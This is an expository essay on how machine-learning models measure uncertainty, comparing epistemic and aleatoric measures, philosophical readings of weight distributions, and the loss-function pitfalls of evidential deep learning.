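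Once forecasts can be used this way, the prior over parameters becomes optional. A statistician can specify only a rule for predicting the next observation, provided that the resulting estimates converge. One way to ensure this is to make the estimates a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its present value. Fong and colleagues see an advantage in specifying predictions, because they concern things people can observe, while parameters "may have no real-world interpretations". *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the machine learning version, which repeatedly generates imaginary data and trains the model with them. The distribution of the resulting parameters is the posterior. *Martingale Posterior Neural Processes* (2023) applies the idea to a family of neural networks, and *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation*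 (2026) uses it to sort data into groups.

The equivalence requires that unlimited data would identify the parameter. Neural networks don't meet this condition, because many different weight settings compute the same function and no observation could tell them apart. Doubt about which of these settings is "right" is therefore not doubt about unseen data. But it doesn't affect the mutual information, because the settings make identical predictions. The mutual information depends only on doubt about which function fits the data source, and under the theorem's other conditions, one can describe that doubt as doubt about future observations without mentioning weights.

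### Two candidates or many

Not everyone accepts that "epistemic" should refer to a fall in predictive uncertainty. Suppose a learner has ruled out every bias for a coin except 0 (two tails) and 1 (two heads), and finds those two equally plausible. The mutual information is then one bit, the maximum, as it was for the two ensemble members that gave 1 and 0. If the learner has instead ruled out nothing and finds every bias between 0 and 1 equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the formula counts the other 0.72 as noise.

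Wimmer and colleagues think the uniform belief should have the higher epistemic uncertainty, because it usually represents complete ignorance, whereas the learner with two candidates "undoubtedly knows more than nothing". Mutual information violates one of the axioms they propose for measures of uncertainty, which requires epistemic uncertainty to be greatest for the uniform belief.

ICLR Blogposts bases its near-zero figure for two candidates on its reading of these axioms. Wimmer and colleagues give no such figure, and another of their axioms supports the opposite conclusion. It requires that epistemic uncertainty not fall when a belief spreads out around an unchanged average. Such a spread turns the uniform belief into the two-candidate belief. A bias of 0.7, for example, becomes 1 seven times out of ten and 0 the other three times. Together, the two axioms give both beliefs the maximum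 epistemic uncertainty. In the strict version, where spreading must *raise* epistemic uncertainty, they contradict each other.

The judgment that two candidates means little uncertainty really comes from the idea that ignorance is the number of possibilities still open. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the standard measure for a finite set, the logarithm of the number of candidates. Compare the learner who has two candidates with one who still considers eleven biases equally plausible, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1:

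| Candidates left | Logarithm of their number | Mutual information with the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (bias 0 or 1) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 11 (0 to 1 in steps of 0.1) | 3.46 bits | 0.36 bits |

The two measures rank the learners in opposite orders because one measures how much there is to learn about the coin, and the other measures how much learning it would improve the forecast. With two candidates, a single toss reveals which coin it is and takes the forecast from 50% to certainty, so the expected fall in uncertainty is exactly one bit. With eleven candidates, there is more to learn about the coin, and the learner may need hundreds of tosses to find the bias. Even then, the next toss will usually remain uncertain, so the forecast improves less.

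Mutual information is therefore a sensible measure of how much a forecast might improve, but a poor measure of how much the learner doesn't know. Wimmer and colleagues are right to say that it measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance. They also show that their preferred measure doesn't fit the usual sum, in which total uncertainty is epistemic plus aleatoric. If a complete novice should have the maximum total and epistemic uncertainty, on the same scale, subtracting one from the other leaves nothing for noise, even if the coin is fair. The difference would be at best a lower bound on the true noise.

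### Choices that move the boundary

So far the learner's inputs and model class have stayed fixed. If the modeller changes either, the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can change even though the data source is the same.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of objects that overlap when the learner sees only one feature of each object. More examples can't settle which class an object in the overlap belongs to. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely, so that uncertainty can be resolved. This reduces aleatoric uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty tends to grow because a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data. Gruber and colleagues make a similar point with a fair die. The roll is pure chance to someone who records only the result, but on a classical view of physics, someone who could measure the die's starting position and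 every movement could predict it.

The model class has a similar effect. In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, the learner must find a rectangle that contains all the positive points in a plane and none of the negative ones. If the sides have to be parallel to the axes, every rectangle that fits the data contains one new point and excludes a second, and only a third point is in doubt. If the rectangle may also be tilted, the same data leave all three points in doubt.

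A model class can also be too small to contain the truth. For example, suppose a machine lays down coins that strictly alternate between heads and tails. A learner that considers only coins with a fixed bias will settle on a 50% chance of heads, and its epistemic score will approach zero, leaving a full bit of apparent noise. A learner that allows each result to depend on the last one will soon predict the machine perfectly. Mutual information doesn't detect the first learner's remaining error, and ICLR Blogposts reports a dispute over what to call it. Some researchers count it as aleatoric because more data won't remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a better model class would.

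With a chatbot, the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can move during a conversation. Suppose a user asks when the sun sets in Cambridge, without saying whether she means the one in England or the one in Massachusetts. Given only those words, further training won't reveal which she meant, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask her, which makes it seem epistemic. As the blog post points out, the input is a string of text both before and after the chatbot asks, so we can't explain the change as a switch to a new problem with new features.

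Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) had already concluded from similar cases in engineering, in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, that the distinction is a practical one. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if she foresees none. Colleagues can use the label to see what she might try to reduce, but it doesn't name a fixed property of the uncertainty.

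They still consider the label meaningful, because shared ignorance makes events depend on one another. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair gives two heads in a row a chance of 0.25. If she is instead unsure of the coin's probability of heads, and her belief about it is Beta(2,2), the chance is 0.30, because a first head makes a bias toward heads more plausible. The extra 0.05 is the variance of her belief, which the variance formula counts as epistemic. Similarly, an engineer who treats an unknown weakness in a batch of steel as independent noise in each beam will underestimate the chance that several beams fail together.

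Many engineers hold that some randomness exists in the world, whatever the modeller intends. *On the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* describes the widely accepted view in risk analysis that aleatory uncertainty comes from the natural variability of random phenomena. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, likewise trace aleatory and epistemic uncertainty to different sources and write of looking "with imperfect glasses at a random reality". In their example of wind on a building, the wind itself varies, and engineers know its long-term statistics only imperfectly, from past records.

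Separating the choice of inputs from its consequences resolves much of this disagreement. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, under the true relationship in nature, and they also insist that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and the data. Both can be true because the modeller decides whether to record wind speed alone or air pressure as well, but not how much the load on the building varies once those readings are known. Her estimate of that variation can be wrong. An epistemic score provides no evidence on whether any variation would remain under a complete physical description, which is a question about determinism.

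### The learner and the world in the estimand

The forecaster who has seen a single head has a score of 0.197 bits, whichever coin she is holding. If the coin is fair, more tosses will raise the entropy of her forecast by 0.082 bits. If it has two heads, they will lower it by the full 0.918. Her beliefs and her method of learning are the same in both cases, so examining her alone could not show how accurate the score is. Examining the coin alone would not be enough either, because more tosses would barely change the forecast of someone who had already tossed it a thousand times. The score therefore estimates the change that more data from the world would make to this particular learner's predictions.

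This supports the part of the origin reading about lack of data. The gap between her present forecast and her eventual one exists because she has seen only one toss. The support is weaker for the part about lack of capacity. The learner that never discovers the alternating machine's pattern fails because its model class is limited, yet its epistemic score still falls toward zero.

Engineers would probably take a positive score to mean that the training data left the answer open, which is a claim about the evidence and what it supports. The argument for the content reading instead treats the score as an estimate of how the learner's own predictions would change, so that facts about the learner can make it correct or incorrect. Consider an ensemble whose weights are permanently frozen. New data would not change its predictions, so the true fall is zero, but its members still disagree, so the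 score is positive. The score is therefore false if it is a claim about the ensemble's future, but few engineers would interpret it that way.

The theory doesn't establish which of these interpretations is correct. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the same number estimates both the long-run fall in predictive entropy and the information expected from the next observation. A researcher picks one as the target and measures the error, but that choice doesn't determine what, if anything, the number represents for the system that computes it.

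## The argument over what a distribution over weights describes

Anyone with a trained network's file can read its weights to the last digit the computer stores. A physicist who has trained five versions of the particle classifier as an ensemble can print all of their weights, but studying them will not change the ensemble's disagreement score for an odd reading.

This supports what we can call the engineer argument. If the distribution over weights represented doubt about which weights the network has, reading the file that stores them would remove the doubt. It does not, so the doubt must be about something else.

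The engineer's knowledge may be irrelevant if the uncertainty belongs to the system, which cannot read its own file. But if the software could read the file and update on it, a distribution about the file's contents should collapse onto the stored setting. The mutual information would then be zero for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. That would not be an improvement, because reading the file gives the system no new information about electrons.

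A better reply is that variational networks have no single setting of the weights to read, and their distribution over weights is the distribution from which the software will draw its next setting. But it would describe that sampling perfectly even before training, or if its spread were absurdly small. Researchers complain that variational networks underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and this complaint would make no sense if the distribution only had to describe the software's sampling correctly.

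The remaining option is to treat each setting of the weights as a hypothesis about the data source. Each hypothesis specifies, for every possible reading, the probability that an electron produced it. The distribution over weights describes how plausible each hypothesis is. New particles provide evidence for or against these hypotheses, but examining the computer more closely does not.

A distribution can preserve a learner's history and still describe something other than that history. In *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*, Skyrms starts by observing that a learner who updates on new evidence loses information about its earlier opinions. One remedy is to keep a diary of the evidence. For a coin, the diary needs only the number of tosses and the number of heads. If the learner starts with a Beta distribution, its two parameters keep this record. But Skyrms describes the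 distribution as one over "the actual physical probability of heads".

The parameters don't even fully describe the learner. Someone who started with every bias equally plausible and saw 100 heads and 100 tails ends up with Beta(101,101). So does someone who started with Beta(51,51) and saw 50 of each. They now hold the same beliefs about the coin's bias, although the first has seen twice as many tosses.

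### Settings that coincide, and settings that are all false

Treating weight settings as hypotheses is difficult because many settings compute the same function. In a network with one layer of ten hidden units, reordering the units changes the list of weights but not the output, and there are 3,628,800 possible orders. If changing the sign of a unit's input only changes the sign of its output, then reversing every weight into and out of that unit also leaves the network's output unchanged. Together, these changes give about 3.7 billion settings for a single function.

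Suppose the data have identified that function, and the learner gives equal probability to all 3.7 billion weight settings that produce it. Its distribution over weights then has an entropy of about 32 bits, even though its forecast is settled for every input. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* lists this entropy among the quantities that researchers have confused with epistemic uncertainty.

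The remedy is to treat the functions as the hypotheses and the settings as different ways of writing them down. This also helps with an objection from Duarte and colleagues about Bayesian networks, that a prior over weights is hard to justify because people have almost no insight into individual weights, and that its meaning changes when the same model is described with different parameters. For example, a learner who finds every bias of a coin equally plausible gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss. If she instead finds every value of the square of the bias equally plausible, she gives heads a chance of two thirds. Both priors seem neutral, but they lead to different predictions. The distribution over functions that a prior produces is therefore what matters, even if the person who chose the prior never considered it.

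Misspecification is a harder problem. Physicists are sure that no setting of their network's weights describes the detector exactly. If each setting is the hypothesis "the detector behaves exactly like this", they should give every setting probability zero, and the distribution makes no sense as a set of beliefs.

A natural response is to change the hypothesis from "this setting is true" to "this setting is the nearest to the truth". Suppose a learner considers only two biases for a coin, 0.2 and 0.6, and the coin is in fact fair. As tosses accumulate, the learner becomes almost certain of 0.6. The usual measure of nearness is the average extra loss per toss compared with using the true bias, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the result. The extra loss is about 0.03 bits for 0.6 and 0.32 bits for 0.2, so 0.6 is the nearer of the two.

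On the nearest-candidate reading, the distribution is partly about the model class, which is the set of functions the network's design makes available. "0.6 is the nearest candidate" would become false if somebody added 0.5 to the list, even if the coin stayed the same. Similarly, if the culprit is absent from an identity parade, a witness who hesitates between the third man and the fifth is unsure which person in the line looks most like the man she saw. Her doubt is about the line as well as the culprit, but it isn't about herself. Likewise, the distribution isn't about the trained network or its stored weights.

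Even this reading fits imperfectly, because Bayes' rule updates as if one candidate were exactly true, so the resulting spread may not be a sensible measure of doubt about which is nearest. For example, a machine might toss a fair coin once, record the result ten times, and then toss again. After 200 records split evenly between heads and tails, a learner who assumes independent tosses has the belief Beta(101,101) about the coin's bias, with a standard deviation of 0.035. But the records come from only 20 tosses, so the learner should be about three times as uncertain about which bias is nearest, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

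A procedure called stacking picks weights for the candidate models that make their weighted average predict best, so the weights don't express belief in the candidates. Duarte and colleagues report that stacking beats Bayesian averaging when the truth lies outside the model class. For the fair coin, the best mixture gives the candidate 0.2 a weight of one quarter and the candidate 0.6 a weight of three quarters, which produces a forecast of exactly 0.5.

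The usual formula gives this mixture an epistemic score of 0.09 bits. More tosses will never lower the score, because the mixture's forecast is already right and its weights are already the best ones. The two candidates disagree, but they are parts of a single forecast, and their disagreement doesn't reflect doubt about anything. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued that a deep ensemble also combines its members rather than searching for the one true hypothesis. If they are right, some of the disagreement among an ensemble's members may not reflect doubt about the world or about the ensemble itself.

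### Expressing uncertainty and reporting it

The argument that the disagreement score is about the model itself starts from facts that everyone accepts. The software calculates the score from the system's own states, and two learners facing the same coin get different scores if they have seen different numbers of tosses. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that people typically associate epistemic uncertainty with "a model's internal information state". In cognitive science, *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) distinguishes first-order representations, which are about things such as objects in view, from higher-order representations, which are about first-order ones, for example their reliability. A score that measures how unreliable a forecast is looks like an obvious candidate for a higher-order representation.

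Everyday language shows why this inference is too quick. Someone who says "It may rain" is talking about the weather, while someone who says "I am unsure whether it will rain" is talking about herself. Both remarks come from the same state of mind, but the first *expresses* uncertainty and the second *reports* it. A friend with a radar image can object to the first by saying "No, it can't, the front has passed", but this doesn't contradict the second, because she was unsure when she said it.

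In *Epistemic Modals* (2007), the philosopher Seth Yalcin gives a sharper test of whether "it might not be raining" simply means "for all I know, it isn't raining". If it did, "Suppose it is raining and I don't know that it is raining" and "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" should be equally acceptable, but only the first is. *Nonfactualism about Epistemic Modality* (2011) adds the case of a dog that comes into the kitchen because it thinks it might be fed. It would be strange to explain this by saying the dog has a belief about its own evidence.

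Yalcin's test also fits the way the epistemic score is calculated. To calculate the aleatoric part, the software in effect supposes that each setting of the weights is correct in turn, and under each supposition the spread over settings disappears. "It might" behaves the same way, since we cannot suppose that a coin is fair and also that its bias might be 0.7. A report of the learner's state would be compatible with the supposition, because we can suppose that the coin is fair and that the learner still has a broad distribution over its bias. Within the calculation, then, the distribution expresses uncertainty about the data source.

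Sarah Moss's *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) explains what the content of such an expression could be. On her account, the content of a belief can be a set of probability distributions. For the belief that rain is at least 60% likely, the set contains every distribution that gives rain a probability of 60% or more. To hold this belief, a person must be at least 60% confident of rain, but she need not think about her own confidence. A broad distribution over a coin's bias can also have this kind of content, such as "the bias might well be far from one half", which is a remark about the coin.

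The comparison shows that a state can belong to a learner, vary with the learner's evidence and be unavailable to anyone with different evidence, without being about the learner. It does not prove that a printed score of 0.531 is an expression, because linguistic tests work on sentences and the score is only a number.

### Probabilities of probabilities

Long before machine learning, statisticians argued over the closely related question of whether a probability can have a probability. Some thought the idea was nonsense. Bruno de Finetti, who held that all probabilities are personal degrees of belief, argued that a statement of probability can't have a probability because it only expresses somebody's opinion and isn't an event that could turn out true or false.

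Leonard Savage objected in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that second-order probabilities would achieve nothing. If someone spreads her belief over several possible probabilities of rain, their average is the ordinary probability she should act on. He also saw no reason to stop at the second level once one had started.

Skyrms answered both of them in *Higher Order Degrees of Belief* (1980). In reply to de Finetti, he distinguished expressing an opinion from reporting one. Saying "rain is 70% likely" may only express an opinion, but it is an ordinary fact that the speaker holds that opinion, and people, including the speaker, can be unsure of this fact. To the charge that second-order probabilities serve no purpose, he replied that they help to describe how opinions change, for instance when a glimpse in poor light changes someone's opinions without making them certain of anything.

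Skyrms seems right on both points, but he is defending something different from a distribution over weights. Suppose a woman is unsure how confident she is that her brother will repay a loan. She could find out by noticing whether she has started to plan around the money, which would be evidence about her own confidence but little evidence about her brother. But a distribution over weights narrows only with more data from the source, which again suggests that the distribution is about the source.

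The coin example also provides an answer to Savage's complaint. The beliefs Beta(2,2) and Beta(101,101) give the same forecast for one toss, so the extra structure makes no difference to a single bet on that toss. But Beta(2,2) gives two heads in a row a higher probability, because greater uncertainty about the coin's bias makes the tosses more strongly correlated. A bet on two heads is therefore worth more under Beta(2,2). That bet depends only on the tosses, so the two distributions differ in what they imply about the coin's behavior.

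De Finetti proved that if someone thinks the order of coin tosses makes no difference to how likely a sequence is, and is prepared to keep forecasting indefinitely, then her forecasts for all possible sequences are exactly those of a person with some distribution over the coin's unknown bias. He rejected probabilities of probabilities, but this result let him use the distribution as a summary of her opinions about observable tosses, not as a belief about a probability. His account of this mathematics, which machine learning also uses, is therefore entirely about the world.

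### Jaynes's A_p distribution

The physicist E. T. Jaynes approached the subject from the reasoner's point of view in "The Ap distribution and rule of succession", a chapter of *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). The chapter discusses an imaginary reasoning robot that has to search everything it has ever learned whenever it gets a new problem, which takes longer as it ages. People manage better because they store general conclusions and forget the details. Jaynes wanted a definite mechanism that would let the robot do the same.

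His two main examples are a penny and Mars. After examining a penny closely and finding it well made, a person gives heads a probability of one half. She might also give one half to the proposition that there was once life on Mars. A single probability can't store the difference between these beliefs, which is like that between the fair coin and the joke-shop coin, and so Jaynes proposed storing a distribution over propositions called A_p. Each is defined by a rule:

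P(A | A_p, E) = p

Here A is the proposition of interest and E is any other evidence. Given A_p, the probability of A is p, whatever E is. The ordinary probability of A is the average of p over its distribution. For the penny, this distribution is a narrow spike at one half, and for Mars it is broad.

*Ap distribution* (2024), a blog post that introduces the idea to a wider audience, describes A_p as a statement about "the probability that I will assign" to A regardless of further evidence. Read literally, this would clearly make A_p a prediction about the reasoner itself. Jaynes encourages this reading in one passage, where he imagines an outer robot that reasons about the world and an inner robot that reasons about what the outer one is doing.

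But the rule can fail for a literal prediction about oneself. Suppose a forecaster knows that tonight a hypnotist will make her certain that the next coin toss will land heads, whatever she learns in the meantime. She knows she will assign heads a probability of 1, but that gives her no reason to assign it 1 now. The rule holds only if she trusts her future opinion, meaning that she already takes it to be a good guide to the coin.

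Several other propositions satisfy the same rule, including "the physical chance of heads is p" and, if the reasoner trusts the expert completely, "a well-informed expert gives heads probability p". Philosophers call rules of this form Miller's principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* gives a version in which a probability is a weighted average of the probabilities assigned in different possible worlds. Haim Gaifman's *A theory of higher order probabilities* (2016), a reprint of a paper from the 1980s, treats probabilities as an agent's degrees of belief and allows the inner probability to be an expert's. The equation is the same in each case, so it doesn't determine whether a second-order distribution is about a coin, an expert or the reasoner.

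Jaynes's *Probability Theory as Logic* warns against the Mind Projection Fallacy, the mistake of treating one's own ignorance as a feature of nature. He argues that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to any physical tendency. The most charitable reading of A_p on his view is therefore "the facts are such that anyone who knew them would give A the probability p", rather than a statement about physical chance.

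This reading also applies to networks. A setting of the weights w stands for whatever information would make the network's forecast under w the right one for every input. A distribution over weights then expresses doubt about which body of information one would end up with. That doubt is about evidence and what it supports, so it isn't purely about physical facts, but it isn't about a particular reasoner either. Jaynes thought that two robots with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and those probabilities aren't about either robot's internal states.

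His warning also applies to someone who sees a high epistemic score and concludes that the particle itself is indefinite. That person has projected ignorance onto the world. The claim "this could be an electron or a proton" avoids this mistake, because it is about the particle and the speaker's ignorance only makes it reasonable to say.

### When a program reads out the score

In practice, separate software computes the mutual information from the distribution and passes on the resulting number. This step might seem to turn an expression of uncertainty into a report, because the number is about the distribution.

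The possibility of a reporting error doesn't show that an uncertainty score is about the model, because ordinary forecasts can be misreported too. If a bug makes the software print 0.1 when the members' disagreement is really 0.531, the printed number is wrong whatever the particle was. Facts about the system's own states seem to make it wrong, as the content reading requires. But if the network calculates an 80% chance of an electron and the same bug makes the screen show 60%, the screen is wrong about the network's output, and the forecast is still about the particle.

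A readout would more plausibly count as a report if it could be wrong about the system even when the software copied everything correctly. Peters and Azimi Asrari describe such a readout. They propose that the brain combines a noisy estimate of how unreliable a perception is at the moment with a learned expectation of how unreliable such perceptions usually are. Both are separate from the perception's actual reliability, so either can mislead the brain about its own perception. For example, mistaken expectations about peripheral vision could explain why people's confidence in what they see there does not match their accuracy.

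The mutual information of an ensemble has no such gap, because it is a fixed function of the members' forecasts and involves no guess about how reliable they are. An engineer could add such a guess by training a small second network to predict how often the classifier is wrong from the disagreement score and other internal signals. If the second network had learned that disagreement over low-energy readings is usually harmless, and a failing sensor later made it harmful, the network's prediction about the classifier's reliability would be false.

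However, once the classifier has answered "electron", the probability that its answer is right is the same as the probability that the particle is an electron. A component that perfectly predicted the probability of an electron would therefore also predict the probability of a right answer, without representing the classifier at all. The comparison with a second classifier's errors, described earlier, could help to show whether the component represents the classifier or only the particle.

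### Thoughts that concern what they do not represent

The options so far have been that a score represents the model or doesn't. John Perry's *Thought without Representation* (1986) describes something in between. Suppose a boy in Palo Alto says "It is raining." His statement is true only if it is raining in Palo Alto, but no word in it stands for Palo Alto. Perry calls the town an unarticulated constituent of the statement.

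The same can be true of thoughts. Perry imagines people in a place he calls Z-land who never travel or talk to anyone from elsewhere. They have no name for Z-land and don't need one. When they see rain and reach for their coats, they succeed only because it is raining in Z-land, so whether their beliefs are true depends on Z-land. Perry says these beliefs *concern* Z-land without being *about* it. If a Z-lander began to phone people in other countries, "it is raining" would no longer be enough, and she would need some way to represent her own place among others.

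A lone learner is in much the same situation. Whether an epistemic score is correct depends on whose score it is, because different training data can leave different questions open. But the learner only ever works with its own data, so it never needs a symbol for them. On Perry's distinction, its score concerns the learner but isn't about it. This gives the learner a larger role than the origin reading does, because the learner helps determine whether the score is correct as well as explaining why the uncertainty exists. The content reading goes further and says that the score represents the model. Finding that a score's correctness depends on the model would not establish this, because Perry's case shows that a thought's truth can depend on a fact the thought doesn't represent.

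His analysis also suggests when a system would need to represent a model explicitly. Suppose a dispatcher program receives scores from two ensembles, trained on different detectors, and sends each reading to the ensemble with the lower score. The dispatcher has to keep track of which score belongs to which ensemble. Like the Z-lander on the telephone, it needs a way to tell them apart, and its records represent the ensembles, at least by label, though the ensembles themselves need not change.

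Some philosophers think Perry puts too much into the content of such remarks. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* finds his arguments inconclusive and holds that "It's raining" has a location-neutral content, namely that it is raining. Listeners look for a place because they care about rain in particular places, where it might soak them or water their carrots. A parallel view of epistemic scores would be that their content involves no learner, and that engineers supply one because they care about a particular machine's mistakes. The dispute makes no difference to the content reading, because the score doesn't represent the model on either view.

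### What a theory of content would add

Theories of content try to explain whether a state represents anything, and what, and the main ones give different answers for an epistemic score. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) explains representation in terms of information, in roughly the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. An ensemble's disagreement score carries complete information about its members' forecasts, because it is calculated from them, and only partial information about the data source. This difference doesn't establish that the score is about the ensemble, because an ordinary forecast carries complete information about the network's final layer, and it would be odd to conclude that every forecast is about the final layer. An information-based theory needs a way to pick out a more distant cause of a signal, rather than the nearest one,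 as what the signal represents. Dretske knew this and tried to supply one, but until the problem is settled, the information a score carries can't determine what the score is about.

Teleosemantic theories explain a signal's content by what the signal is for. In Ruth Millikan's version, from *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the content depends on the part of the system that uses the signal. Roughly, it is the condition that has to hold for the user to succeed in the way that explains why such signals persist. Two machines could therefore use the same number as an epistemic score but with different contents. Suppose a high score in one machine triggers a request for a label, and engineers have kept this arrangement because such labels improved later forecasts. The high score then means that a label here would teach this learner something. If the other machine sends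 high-scoring readings to a physicist, and engineers have kept that arrangement because the network would often have been wrong, a high score means that the network's forecast is likely to be mistaken.

Both conditions refer to the learner, so they come closer to the content reading than anything in the mathematics does. It is less clear whether they make the score a representation *of* the learner. Peter Carruthers and Joëlle Proust disagree over a similar question, whether an animal that monitors its own uncertainty has to represent that uncertainty. A defender of Perry could say that a machine that requests labels succeeds because of facts about itself, just as a Z-lander stays dry because of facts about Z-land.

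On a simpler view, a printed number means whatever its users agree it means. If a detector's manual defines the score as "disagreement among the five networks", then the score is about the five networks. A manual could just as easily do the same for the tally program's margin, so the convention gives no reason to credit either system with representing itself.

Teleosemantics also makes a score's history important. In the methods discussed so far, training shapes the forecasts, and engineers then calculate how much they disagree. Training never rewards the system for disagreeing in the right places, so any function the score has comes from the engineers. Engineers can instead make the uncertainty estimate one of the network's outputs, so that training adjusts the weights when the estimate is wrong. The estimate's function would then come from its own successes and failures, and what it had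 the function of indicating would depend on what the training objective rewarded.

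## Networks trained to output their own uncertainty

The best-known method of this kind is evidential deep learning. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, developed it for classification. An ordinary classifier ends with one probability per class. An evidential classifier ends with one non-negative number per class, which its designers call evidence. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution over the K class probabilities:

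D(p | α) = p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1) / B(α)

B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. With two classes, the Dirichlet distribution is the Beta distribution from the coin examples. A single network produces a second-order distribution in one pass, whereas an ensemble needs several networks to produce a spread of forecasts.

With K classes and parameters α_k that sum to S, the forecast for class k is α_k / S and the *uncertainty mass* is K / S. If the network outputs (2,2) for one input and (101,101) for another, both forecasts are fifty-fifty, but the uncertainty mass is 2/4 = 0.5 for the first input and 2/202, or about 0.01, for the second. The remaining mass is belief in the individual classes, which is 0.25 each for the first input and about 0.495 each for the second.

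The forecaster with the joke-shop coin reached these two distributions by counting tosses. A network usually gets one label for each training image, so it can't get its distributions by counting. It has to learn from a loss function which numbers to output.

Sensoy and colleagues imagine drawing a set of class probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and taking its squared error against the label. Averaging over all possible draws gives

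loss = sum over k of [(y_k − p̂_k)² + p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1)]

where p̂_k is the forecast for class k, and y_k is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. The first term is the error of the forecast and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. They also tried two logarithmic losses, but found that these produced too much evidence. (One of them is still in use, in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025).)

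The training loss also includes a penalty, or regularizer, for departing from the uniform distribution Dirichlet(1, …, 1), which represents having no evidence. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The calculation leaves out evidence for the correct class, so only misleading evidence adds to the penalty. The weight of the penalty rises from zero to one over the first ten passes through the training data.

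For numerical outcomes, Amini and colleagues proposed a version with four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019). These describe a distribution over the mean and variance of a bell curve. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) takes γ as the prediction, β / (α − 1) as the aleatoric variance, and the aleatoric variance divided by ν as the epistemic variance. If a network predicts 20 degrees with ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1.

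### Why the output looks like a self-report

Sensoy and colleagues object that a conventionally trained network "remains ignorant to its prediction confidence". They ask whether a network trained on handwritten digits could say "I do not know" when shown a picture of a cat. In their framework, an uncertainty mass of 1 is the formal equivalent of that answer. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) likewise describes the networks as "analysts" who hold subjective opinions.

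Their main illustration is a gradually rotated handwritten 1. An ordinary network assigns high probability to the digit being a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between about 110 and 130. In the evidential network, the class probabilities drop sharply and the uncertainty mass rises after about 50 degrees.

Training shapes this number directly, so on a teleosemantic theory it could represent the network's ignorance, provided that training rewarded the network for making the two match. The rotated digit shows only that the number responds to an unfamiliar input, so we still need to check whether the loss rewards such a match.

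### What the loss rewards

If a toss lands heads, the output (2,2) has an error term of 0.5 and a variance term of 0.1, for a total of 0.6. The output (101,101) has the same error term but a variance term of only about 0.0025, for a total of about 0.5025. The totals are the same if the toss lands tails. Without the penalty, the more concentrated output therefore always has the lower loss, even if the network was trained on only two tosses.

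The penalty prevents this, but it doesn't make uncertainty fall as data accumulates. If a fair coin gives an even split of heads and tails, the output with the lowest loss at full penalty is about (1.12, 1.12), with an uncertainty mass of 0.89, whether the coin has been tossed ten times or ten million. If the only toss so far landed heads, the loss keeps falling as the network's output evidence for heads grows without limit, and the uncertainty mass goes to zero. Real training stops before that point, and a network's outputs for similar inputs constrain one another, but the objective still favors less uncertainty after a single toss than after ten million evenly split ones.

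Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, turned this kind of worry into theorems. They consider repeated tosses of one coin and ask for two things from the output that minimizes the loss:

- Its expected uncertainty should never rise as tosses accumulate, and should fall at some point.
- With endless tosses, it should converge to a single spike at the coin's true probability of heads.

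Their first theorem covers losses without a penalty. For a convex loss such as squared error, replacing a spread of probabilities with its average never increases the expected loss. This is Jensen's inequality, which the arithmetic above illustrates. A spike therefore minimizes the loss at every sample size, and the first requirement fails. Two further theorems add a penalty on the whole distribution, with a fixed weight λ for every toss. According to these theorems, a large λ prevents the output from converging to a spike, and a small λ produces a spike straight away.

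Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the proofs with a penalty wrongly treat the entropy of a spike as zero. For a continuous distribution it is minus infinity, so a spike has an infinite penalty and the claim about small λ fails. This correction strengthens the case against the method, because it means that no positive λ, however small, lets the output converge to the truth.

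With a logarithmic loss, one can work out the best output exactly. If f is the share of heads in the data, it is

Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ)

Starting from a uniform belief, Bayes' rule gives Beta(1 + Nf, 1 + N(1 − f)) after N tosses. The two formulas are the same except that 1/λ has replaced N. For an even split, λ = 0.5 gives (2,2) and λ = 0.005 gives (101,101). An engineer can therefore lower the uncertainty mass from 0.5 to 0.01 by changing λ, without collecting any data.

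(A simulation by Bengs and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best output falls from 6.53 bits at 100 tosses to 4.87 at 1,000, although their conclusion says that uncertainty does not decrease with sample size. These are the values one gets by applying the penalty once to the whole data set instead of once per toss, and in that case the output does narrow much as a Bayesian belief would.)

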